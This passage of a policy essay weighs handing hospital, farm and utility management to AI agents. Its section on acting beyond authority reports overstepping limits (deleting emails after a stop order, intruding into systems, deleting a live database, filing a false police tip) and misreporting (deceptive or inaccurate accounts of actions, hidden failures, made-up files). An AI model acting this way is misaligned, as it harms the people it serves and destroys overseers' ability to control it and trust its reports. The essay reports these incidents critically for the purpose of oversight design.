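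The second version also can't give a reliable score in the first hour of a visit without a blood count. Depending on the site, 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no usable prediction beforehand.

A nurse can dismiss a false alert after looking at the patient, but an AI manager that reserved an intensive care bed for every alert would quickly fill the unit with people who didn't need it. Missing scores are also dangerous if the system treats patients without one as low risk. The mandate would need to state that a missing score means the risk is unknown.

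An AI system can lack important information because it was never recorded. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) discusses an experimental system from Imperial College London that recommends fluids and drugs for sepsis. Hospitals can't record some fluid losses electronically, so the system could recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

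Early signs of failure include more late or blank entries and a mismatch between the records and a physical count. Someone at the invented hospital could walk round each morning and check the beds against the AI manager's list. Patel and colleagues note that the accuracy of such models can change over time and from place to place, so a successful test before launch is not enough. A human duty manager who relied on the same screen would make many of the same mistakes, although she could also go to the ward and look.

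### Acting beyond its authority

An AI manager can exceed its authority because it loses track of a limit or because it treats the limit as an obstacle to finishing its task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an apparent case of forgetting. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and her instruction apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory, much as old orders had at the Stockholm café. The agent started deleting emails and continued after she told it from her phone to stop.

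OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because of behaviour that forgetting does not explain. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it had also become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An operating body wants an AI manager that persists when a supplier doesn't answer, but the same persistence could lead it to exceed a spending limit.

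The UK's AI Security Institute found related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some simulations GPT-6 Astra identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning, but took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

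Other incidents had real effects. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI attributed this to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" (quoted in Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). An OpenAI agent also accessed an Australian health database. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, 2026). At PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, a coding agent ran into an access problem, tried to fix it without being asked, and deleted the company's live database (Brinsa, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, 2026).

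SmarterArticles reports that in a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, AI agents exceeded the authority they had been given in 19.2 per cent of test runs. A test run is a whole task with many steps, and most bed allocations offer little reason to exceed a limit, so the invented hospital shouldn't expect 230 breaches a day from its 1,200 decisions. A better comparison would be an AI manager that has used up its budget for agency nurses and still has a ward to staff. It might charge the nurses to the training budget. The ward would have enough staff that night, and the accounts department might be the first to notice the breach.

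An AI agent's small unauthorised steps are an early sign of trouble even when they turn out well, though staff may be tempted to overlook them. Differences between the agent's account and independent records are another sign. A security specialist quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that agents sometimes take an action nobody intended and then report that all went well. The operating body should therefore check the agent's daily summary against bank statements, stock counts and the accounts of staff who were on duty.

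An operating body that asks its AI provider to explain a near miss may get an uncertain answer. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had prepared to copy outgoing emails secretly to an unauthorised recipient but had not done so. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but wasn't sure.

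Human employees exceed their authority too, sometimes for money and sometimes to help a patient. But they can lose their jobs, and they usually understand limits that nobody has written down. They also work slowly enough that a colleague has some chance of stopping them.

### One provider behind many institutions

If hundreds of hospitals buy the same AI system, they may all have the same fault at once, and patients can't avoid it by going to the next town. Patel and colleagues put Epic's share of the American inpatient market at 41.3 per cent. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model. More than 100 organisations still used the first, nearly three years after Epic had released the better one.

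An update can spread a new fault even faster. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, an institution whose AI manager updated automatically could have ended up overnight with one that was more capable but less attentive to its mandate. Tests that measured only task performance would have shown an improvement.

Buying from different companies gives limited protection, because their systems can share the same flaws. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was typical of its industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Two hospitals with different suppliers could easily have made the same mistake. AI managers sold under different names may also run on the same language model. Two agents in Anthropic's shop trial shared blind spots for this reason.

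A shared provider also has advantages. It can send a correction to every customer and find patterns that don't show up in one hospital's data. The manufacturer in the American case had records on millions of patients to check the researchers' findings against. Adjusting a model to each site can make its errors less uniform, but it also makes results from one site less useful for predicting how the model will perform at another.

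The early sign is the same unusual complaint at several institutions soon after an update. Each hospital might dismiss it as a temporary problem, so a regulator or a group of customers has to compare reports and know which version each institution was running. Human-run hospitals also share software, guidelines and staffing agencies, but their managers don't all change how they make decisions at once.

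### How quickly harm occurs, and who notices

The same mistake can be a nuisance in one setting and fatal in another. The table gives rough judgements rather than measured rates.

| Setting | How soon a bad decision can cause harm | What people can reverse | Who may notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Minutes or hours for a patient who is getting worse, days for a poor purchasing decision | A supply order or a rota, but not a missed emergency treatment | Nurses, patients and relatives |
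| Farm | Hours for animals without water or ventilation, often days or weeks for crops | A feed order or watering schedule, but not dead animals or a missed planting season | Farm workers, if any are on site |
| Water supply | Minutes for lost pressure, hours or days for illness from contamination | Usually the supply itself, but not an illness | Users for pressure or taste, laboratories for most germs |
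| Power supply | Seconds | Usually the supply itself, but not harm to someone who relies on medical equipment at home | Users, many at the same time |

Researchers can sometimes measure how quickly delays in hospital care harm patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Reviewing an AI system's decisions the next day might be soon enough to correct an irrigation schedule, but it would be too late for a patient who needed a bed the night before.

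Patients can often complain, though an unconscious patient can't and a confused one may not be believed. Animals depend on someone noticing that they aren't eating normally, so a farm that uses an AI manager to cut staff may lose the people most likely to spot the AI's mistakes. Water users quickly report a dry tap, but contaminated water can look and taste normal, so a utility can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the water is safe.

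### What a fair comparison would measure

People who favour AI managers can fairly point out that human management fails in all these ways. In a British study, *Preliminary results of a feasibility study of the use of information technology*, software flagged patients who met the criteria for referral with suspected bowel cancer. Some general practices left the list unread for weeks or months, despite reminders. One patient died of the disease several months after being flagged, before anyone had reviewed their records. The software worked, but the practices lacked the time and procedures to act on its list.

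When the newer sepsis model correctly flagged a patient, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before staff first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. Earlier warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model saved lives.

A fair test would compare the AI manager and its supervisors with the institution's existing managers, given similar patients, budgets and staffing. It would count deaths, injuries and long waits as well as the share of correct decisions, and show which groups suffered these harms. It would also record breaches of authority, how long people took to find and correct each error, and the full cost of supervision.

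A trial of an AI manager would have to run long enough to include rare failures. Suppose a hospital makes 1,200 management decisions a day, and its human managers get 1 per cent of them wrong, or 12 a day, while the AI manager gets six wrong. Over a year, the AI manager would make 2,190 fewer errors. But if it misread one discharge rule and made 240 errors a day as a result, it would lose that advantage in just over nine days. If such a misreading happened about once a year, a one-month trial would probably miss it, and the AI manager would appear to make half as many errors as the staff.

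A trust could learn more from a short trial by planting faults in a simulation, such as an ambiguous discharge rule or a false bed count, and timing how long the staff and the AI manager each take to notice them.

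## Deciding which powers to hand over and which to keep

Even an AI manager that did well in such trials shouldn't receive every power at once. The invented hospital's 1,200 routine decisions a day range from reordering gloves to choosing who waits for a bed, and its trust could sensibly hand over supply orders long before bed allocation. The trust can list the decisions, sort them by the consequences of a mistake and check which ones the law requires people to make. It can then hand over the rest in stages.

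### Listing and sorting the decisions

Departments and budget headings are too broad for the list. "Purchasing" covers both a box of gloves and a ten-year lease on a scanner, so the trust has to split it by price, supplier and length of contract. The list should also include choices that staff make without thinking of them as decisions, such as whose complaint to answer first or whom to ring when a night shift is short. Some powers include others. At Andon Market, control of the rota in effect included the power to close the shop, because nobody came to open it when Luna got the schedule wrong.

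For each decision, the trust can ask how bad a mistake could be, whether anyone could undo it, how long they would have to correct it, and whether it would affect someone's rights. Whether that time is enough depends on how long people need to notice and fix the mistake. Suppose the AI manager orders too little saline. If someone counts the stock once a day and an emergency delivery takes another day, the hospital can fix the error within two days, before a five-day reserve runs out. A patient whose breathing is getting worse may need help within an hour, so a daily check would come too late.

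Rights can outweigh good answers to the other questions about whether to hand over a power. A water company that cuts off a household over a disputed bill can reconnect it within hours, perhaps with no lasting harm, but the household still has a strong claim to a hearing before the cutoff.

The trust should also rate the harm from a whole day of identical errors, because a mistake that is trivial once, such as sending a cleaner to the wrong room, isn't trivial when it affects every cleaner all day.

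### What administrative law offers

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for lessons in American administrative law, which controls what government agencies may do and how. His subject is the use of AI to govern AI, for example to set the level of risk at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation. He compares AIs to agencies because an agency knows more about its field than the legislators and judges who oversee it, and may drift away from the purpose they gave it. He doesn't discuss hospitals, but a hospital trust would face both problems with an AI manager.

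American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the courts have accepted phrases as vague as "the public interest", and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle in only one year, 1935. The trust should set a stricter standard for its instructions to the AI manager. "Run the hospital efficiently" would be a poor instruction because almost any allocation of beds could satisfy it. "Give the next suitable bed to the patient at greatest risk from waiting" is better because an inspector could check the AI manager's decisions against it.

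Some decisions may be unsuitable for delegation. American courts expect Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency power over a major question, and Caputo suggests that people might keep certain choices about AI for themselves, such as how to design the rules for its military use. At the invented hospital, the equivalents would be closing a ward or changing the rule for which patients come first.

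Judges often can't tell whether an agency's technical decision was correct, but they can check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the evidence. They reject a justification that the agency thought of afterwards, even if it is plausible. A hospital trust could borrow this approach by having the AI manager record the facts and the rule behind each bed allocation when it makes the decision.

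The last idea Caputo borrows is participation by the people affected. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. An AI manager that makes fifty decisions an hour can't consult people about each one, but the trust can consult them about the rules the AI manager follows. Nurses who saw a draft discharge rule, for example, could point out where it was ambiguous.

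The comparison between an AI manager and an agency is weakest where the agency's accountability depends on its people. A parliamentary committee can question an agency's director, compare her answers with those of her staff and press for her removal. That prospect encourages her to take care. A junior official who dislikes an order can also object or resign. A hospital trust can switch off or replace an AI manager, but patients still have no one to question.

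Caputo thinks AI might eventually do better than agencies at giving reasons for decisions, because researchers can monitor a model's written reasoning and study its internal workings, which they can't do with an official. This is still only a hope, because a model's account of its own conduct can be wrong, as GPT-6.1 Astra's sometimes was in OpenAI's tests. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law fits some of these problems badly. A trust can still adopt the procedures if it also names an executive who must answer for the AI manager's decisions and can lose her job over them.

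### When a computer's letter is not a decision

Courts might not treat what an automated system sends out as a decision. In 2014, an officer at the Australian Taxation Office entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. It offered to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the office later pursued him for more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it.

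Two of the three judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and the officer had never concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal meaning of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that officials shouldn't be able to disown something they had issued in the form of a decision.

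The case concerned a template rather than AI, and one country's tax law, but a similar dispute could arise with an AI manager. A public water authority's AI manager could agree in writing to cancel a customer's bill after a leak, and the authority could later claim that no one had decided to. The customer would then have to pay because the authority had chosen to automate. Australia's social security law avoids this problem by treating a decision made by an approved computer program as the responsible official's own. Where no such law exists, an operating body could publicly promise to honour whatever its AI manager tells people when acting within its powers.

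### Decisions that the law reserves to people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that include safeguards. If a decision uses health data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. European regulators' guidance lists access to health services as an example of a significant effect. An order for saline falls outside the article, and a move between two similar wards probably does too, but choosing who gets the last intensive care bed almost certainly falls within it.

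A trust can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve" afterwards. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025 for most data but kept tighter rules for health data, and the European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025, so an operating body needs to check the current text. The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

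American limits on AI tend to cover one kind of decision at a time. Texas Senate Bill 815, passed in 2025, bars health insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). Only a qualified person may find that a treatment is unnecessary or experimental, and the state's insurance department can audit how insurers use such systems. A California law of September 2026 targets dismissals decided by AI alone. Even where a person makes the final decision, as at Andon's boutique, an AI manager that controls rotas and keeps the attendance records could strongly influence who gets fired.

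The Texas law restricts refusals but not approvals, which is a useful distinction for an operating body. A wrong refusal may leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. For other decisions, such as prescriptions, approval may be more dangerous because an unsuitable drug can injure someone.

### How much independence doctors would accept

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, cannot make law, but its policies influence legislators and hospitals. In June 2026 its delegates opposed replacing a doctor's review of insurance coverage with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. According to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), they also called for regular audits of such tools, including after a significant change to the model, its training data or the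 clinical guidelines. Pierce reports that AMA policy requires AI used in treatment to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating doctor, with safety data that others can audit.

An older AMA policy, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), calls for a doctor to exercise judgement earlier in the care plan the greater the potential harm to a patient. The invented hospital could apply this to beds by having a doctor set each patient's priority before the AI manager plans the ward. If the doctor saw only the finished plan, changing one patient's place would mean moving several others.

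The framework that the association released on 13 October leaves more room for AI. According to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central idea is that an AI system earns authority through evidence and keeps it through performance. The framework sets out four groups of questions: what clinical function the system performs; what shows that it can do so and what happens if it fails; what it may do and under whose oversight; and who is responsible. Providers should return to the questions about evidence and authority as the system is used. This implies that an AI system can also lose authority, for example when its provider replaces the underlying model. The framework isn't binding and covers clinical work, but the same questions suit a power station or a dairy.

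The American Medical Association calls for keeping doctors in the loop, but it has also proposed billing codes for algorithms' analyses of scans, laboratory tests and heart recordings done without a doctor's involvement at the point of care, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. In November its delegates backed legal protection for doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation (NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). Without such protection, doctors with the formal power to overrule an AI system might be afraid to do so.

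Other writers think doctors' supervision will itself become a hazard. An opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 claims that generative AI already matches or beats doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports the piece's prediction that superior autonomous systems will probably be ready for some, maybe many, of these tasks by 2030. The writers expect AI alone to do better than a doctor working with AI, partly because doctors who rely on it will lose skills. If they are right, requiring a doctor to approve everything would eventually harm patients.

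This argument deserves a serious answer, because a human check that makes decisions worse is hard to defend. But it is an opinion and a forecast, and some of its writers have money at stake. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the writers include the chief executive of Curai Health, the founder of Khosla Ventures and academics from the University of Pennsylvania. The doctors' association also has an interest in doctors' work. The five tasks leave out much of what an AI manager would do, and a trust can learn little from a system's skill at diagnosis about whether it can staff a ward in January.

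*Beyond the Exam* argues that some clinical decisions should stay under human authority however capable the AI becomes, because tests of skill can't show that a system can be held accountable as a doctor can. This is persuasive when a patient is owed an explanation from someone responsible for her care, but less so for a ventilator alarm that must respond within seconds.

### Utah's handover of prescription renewals

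Utah has tried the gradual approach with real patients. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to let its AI system renew prescriptions, and it announced the pilot in January 2026. Although the system performs one narrow task and doesn't manage an institution, the state still had to decide what to hand over, who would check the system's work and when the checks could be reduced. The documents from the pilot are public.

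The signed agreement, published as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the system renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It then applies clinical guidelines and approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back.

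State and federal law are both technically obstacles to letting AI renew prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Utah also agreed not to discipline clinicians whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never considered it. By contrast, the tax office disowned its letter to Pintarich because nobody had made the decision it seemed to contain.

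The checks shrink over three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be much stricter than 250 patients overall. In Baum and Laux's terms, the doctor is a gate in phase one. By phase two, the prescription has already gone out, so the pharmacist is the last professional who can stop it before the patient takes the drug.

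The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing. In reply to critics, Utah Department of Commerce (2026) wrote that the system must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins. Without a threshold, the company and the state could disagree in good faith about whether the system had met that requirement.

Even a perfect record over 250 patients would leave a lot of doubt. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 200, it would still have about a 29 per cent chance of making none with the first 250. At one in 1,000, the chance would be 78 per cent.

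The state published results after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and doctors thought 31 per cent of these referrals were overcautious.

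At those rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 that the AI was ready to renew but a doctor wanted to look into further. In phase three, a sample of 5 to 10 per cent would typically pick up three to six of them. Most might be harmless. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* put the risk in the reported disagreements at minor to moderate at most. It is also unclear how often two doctors would have disagreed about the same patients, which makes the 91 per cent figure hard to judge.

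The same update reported no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. Doctronic's own study found that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. That figure and the 91 per cent come from different tasks, which is a good reason not to grant one power based on a test of another.

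The choice of drugs drew less attention than the phases but may matter more. The company's proposal says the listed drugs have low potential for abuse and established safety profiles. The list includes vitamin D, but also apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself disturb the heart's rhythm. A drug with low potential for abuse can still be dangerous to renew without a proper check. Sorting the list by how much harm a wrong renewal could do, and how quickly anyone would notice, might have put apixaban and flecainide in a later stage than vitamin D.

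Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained that the state had not consulted it. The board recommended suspending the pilot immediately, warning that patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In the state's next prescribing pilot, Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes eight acne creams and gels, met the board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. A doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent each month.

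Utah announced Nolla's pilot and two others in October. August AI renews long-term medicines, and Expect Fitness plans pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so reaching a certain number of patients isn't enough. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. This is better than relying mainly on a company's monthly reports about its own product.

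Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's agreement limits the company to the activities in its proposal, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But officials can amend the proposal in writing. An institution that had since cut its staff would find it much harder to end such an agreement.

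### Stages and powers for an AI manager

A trust couldn't simply copy Utah's numbers, because the invented hospital's AI manager would make 250 decisions in five hours, possibly all on a quiet day. Each stage should require a minimum number of decisions and last long enough to include a winter surge, a holiday weekend and a failure of the bed system. The trust should set the pass marks before it sees the results, and a named executive should sign off each move to the next stage. After a major model update or a serious breach of its limits, the AI manager should go back at least one stage.

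The table gives a reasonable end point for the invented hospital, and for a farm and utilities with similar staffing. These are judgements, and local law may require more caution. An AI manager that "decides" acts within its written mandate without waiting for anyone. One that "decides with notice" first tells the people affected and a supervisor, who can stop the decision before it takes effect. "Proposes only" means nothing happens until a person approves.

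| Institution | Decision | AI manager's power | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Reorder gloves and saline from approved suppliers, up to a set sum | Decides | Stock counts reveal mistakes, and reserves give time to correct them |
| Hospital | Give a routine ward bed to a patient whom a clinician has cleared to move | Decides with notice | The ward nurse may know something that the records don't show |
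| Hospital | Change a nurse's shift next week | Decides with notice | It affects her private life, and there is time for her to object |
| Hospital | Allocate the last intensive care bed | Proposes only | A mistake can kill within hours, and patients are owed a doctor's judgement |
| Hospital | Dismiss an employee | No role | A livelihood is at stake, and the AI manager's own records may be in dispute |
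| Farm | Irrigate a field within its water allowance | Decides | Harm usually develops over days, and the next watering can correct it |
| Farm | Adjust a livestock shed's ventilation within a set temperature range | Decides | Animals can't wait for approval, and a separate thermostat can take over |
| Farm | Cull a sick animal | Proposes only | Nobody can undo it, and a vet should examine the animal |
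| Water | Move the chlorine dose outside its approved range | Proposes only | An error could reach thousands of people who can't taste it |
| Water | Disconnect a household for an unpaid bill | Proposes only | Someone must hear the household's side first |
| Power | Decide which districts lose supply first in a shortage | No role | This sets one group's safety against another's, and officials can settle the order in advance |
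| Any | Change its own mandate, spending limit or supervision | No role | It could remove the limits that make its other powers acceptable |

A mistake in ventilating a farm shed or allocating intensive care beds can kill quickly, but only the ventilation should be handed to an AI manager. Anyone can measure the shed's temperature, and its thermostat doesn't depend on the AI, much like the independent limits on Google's cooling plant. People should keep the decision about beds because no instrument can measure which of two patients has the better claim to one.

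The disconnection row is the hardest to defend as it stands. A company that sends one clerk 300 proposed disconnections a day still has a person in the process, but that person can't properly consider each household's case. If the company can't afford enough staff to do so, it should disconnect fewer people or give the AI manager no role in choosing them.

Powers that look safe one by one can add up to a power the trust meant to keep. An AI manager with no authority to close a ward could still empty it by leaving its shifts unfilled and sending new patients elsewhere. For a similar problem, the allocation of safety testers at an AI company, Caputo suggests having people sign off on very large movements of resources. The invented hospital's trust could apply the same check to each week's total changes. Once the AI manager had moved more than, say, a tenth of a ward's beds or nursing hours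 in a week, any further move would need the duty manager's approval, even if each earlier one had been within its powers.

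## What human approval of decisions can and cannot catch

Several powers in that table are safe only if a person reads the AI manager's proposal and notices when it is wrong. AI agents in health care already work under near-total human oversight because of concerns about safety, regulation and liability, according to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026). EU law will soon require human oversight for many uses of AI in hospitals and utilities.

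### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14, one of three articles about the people who oversee these systems, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. Under the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

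The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the operating body to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. The body must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. A trust that gave a duty manager access to the system but no time to review its decisions would have trouble showing that it had supported her.

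Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must state whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and how anyone can complain. The article exempts safety systems in critical infrastructure, so a waterworks could let AI control its chlorine dose without this assessment, although other safety law would still apply.

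The Act classifies uses rather than institutions, so the same AI manager could be high-risk when it ranks nurses but not when it orders gloves. The table applies the Act's lists to the kinds of decision an AI manager might make. Entries marked "probably" are judgements, since no court has ruled on them.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
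| Deciding for a public authority who is eligible for health services | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Giving routine ward beds to patients whom a clinician has cleared | Probably not | None |
| Hiring, promoting, dismissing or monitoring staff, or assigning work by their behaviour or traits | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
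| Filling a rota from staff availability alone | Probably not | None |
| Safety components in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Irrigating fields or feeding animals | No | None |

The utility row depends on a definition that the EU rewrote in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, software meant solely for efficiency or performance has no safety function. But the definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger people, so a company that dosed chlorine with AI probably couldn't avoid the rules by calling the software a cost-saving tool.

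Farming isn't on the list, so a farm comes under these oversight duties mainly if its AI manager also manages the workers. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery, which would include many farm machines, to the EU's separate machinery rules. By 2 August 2028, those rules must reflect the Act's design requirements, including the one for human oversight, but the Omnibus doesn't require them to copy Article 26's duties for whoever uses the machine.

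The EU postponed all these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For listed uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, the duties were originally due on 2 August 2026, as National Law Review notes. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists separately, must eventually comply even if they don't change. Their original deadline under the Act was August 2030. An AI manager might lose its exemption sooner because providers often replace the underlying language model, but regulators have yet to settle whether that counts as a significant change.

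### Why people approve wrong decisions

In an experiment on automation bias published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to judge how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a category for each scan, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced group chose the right category for about 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. No patient's care depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than at work.

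Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors were randomly divided into two groups and diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model available. One group received the advice unaltered. For the other, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. The first group scored 85 per cent on average and the second 73 per cent. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that a training course may not be enough to stop doctors from being misled by incorrect AI advice.

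Anchoring has a similar effect. People agree more readily with an answer if they see it before forming their own. If a duty manager's screen already shows Mrs Jones in bed 14, the manager has to think of a reason to move her. With a blank bed plan, the manager would have to ask who needs bed 14 most.

Human approval becomes less reliable with repetition. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. If almost every request is fine, people have little incentive to read the next one carefully.

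Rare errors are also harder to spot. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. If an AI manager gets six of its 1,200 daily decisions wrong, its errors are half as common as the tools in the second case. Checking bed transfers is a different task from searching pictures, but a duty manager would face a similar problem. As the AI manager becomes more reliable, she sees mistakes less often and may be more likely to overlook the next one.

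A supervisor who only approves decisions can also lose track of what is going on. A bed manager who places patients herself knows that the surgical ward is short of a nurse and that a patient in bay three has been getting confused at night. If she only approves transfers, she may know neither, and may not notice that a transfer is odd. Reading more of the agent's records may not help. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents' records of their plans and actions are long and change quickly, and that their explanations for what they did can be misleading. Some agents have hidden failures or made up files.

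### The hours that checking takes

Suppose the invented hospital's trust required a person to approve every decision. At two minutes each, 1,200 decisions would need 40 hours of review a day. The two duty managers have only 16 hours between them, even with no breaks or other work. They could read 480 decisions properly, or all 1,200 at 48 seconds each. Even if their shifts don't overlap, nobody is on duty for eight hours, so about 400 decisions would have to wait until morning. That delay would leave a patient in the emergency department on a trolley overnight.

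The trust might instead have them check a random 60 decisions a day afterwards, which would take an hour each. If six of the 1,200 are wrong, the sample will contain an average of 0.3 errors a day. A manager who recognises 70 per cent of the errors she sees would then find 0.21 a day, which is about one every five days, or one in every 29 errors that occur.

Random checks are still worth doing because they quickly find repeated mistakes, such as misreading the discharge rule. But a trust shouldn't describe them as a way to prevent harm to individual patients.

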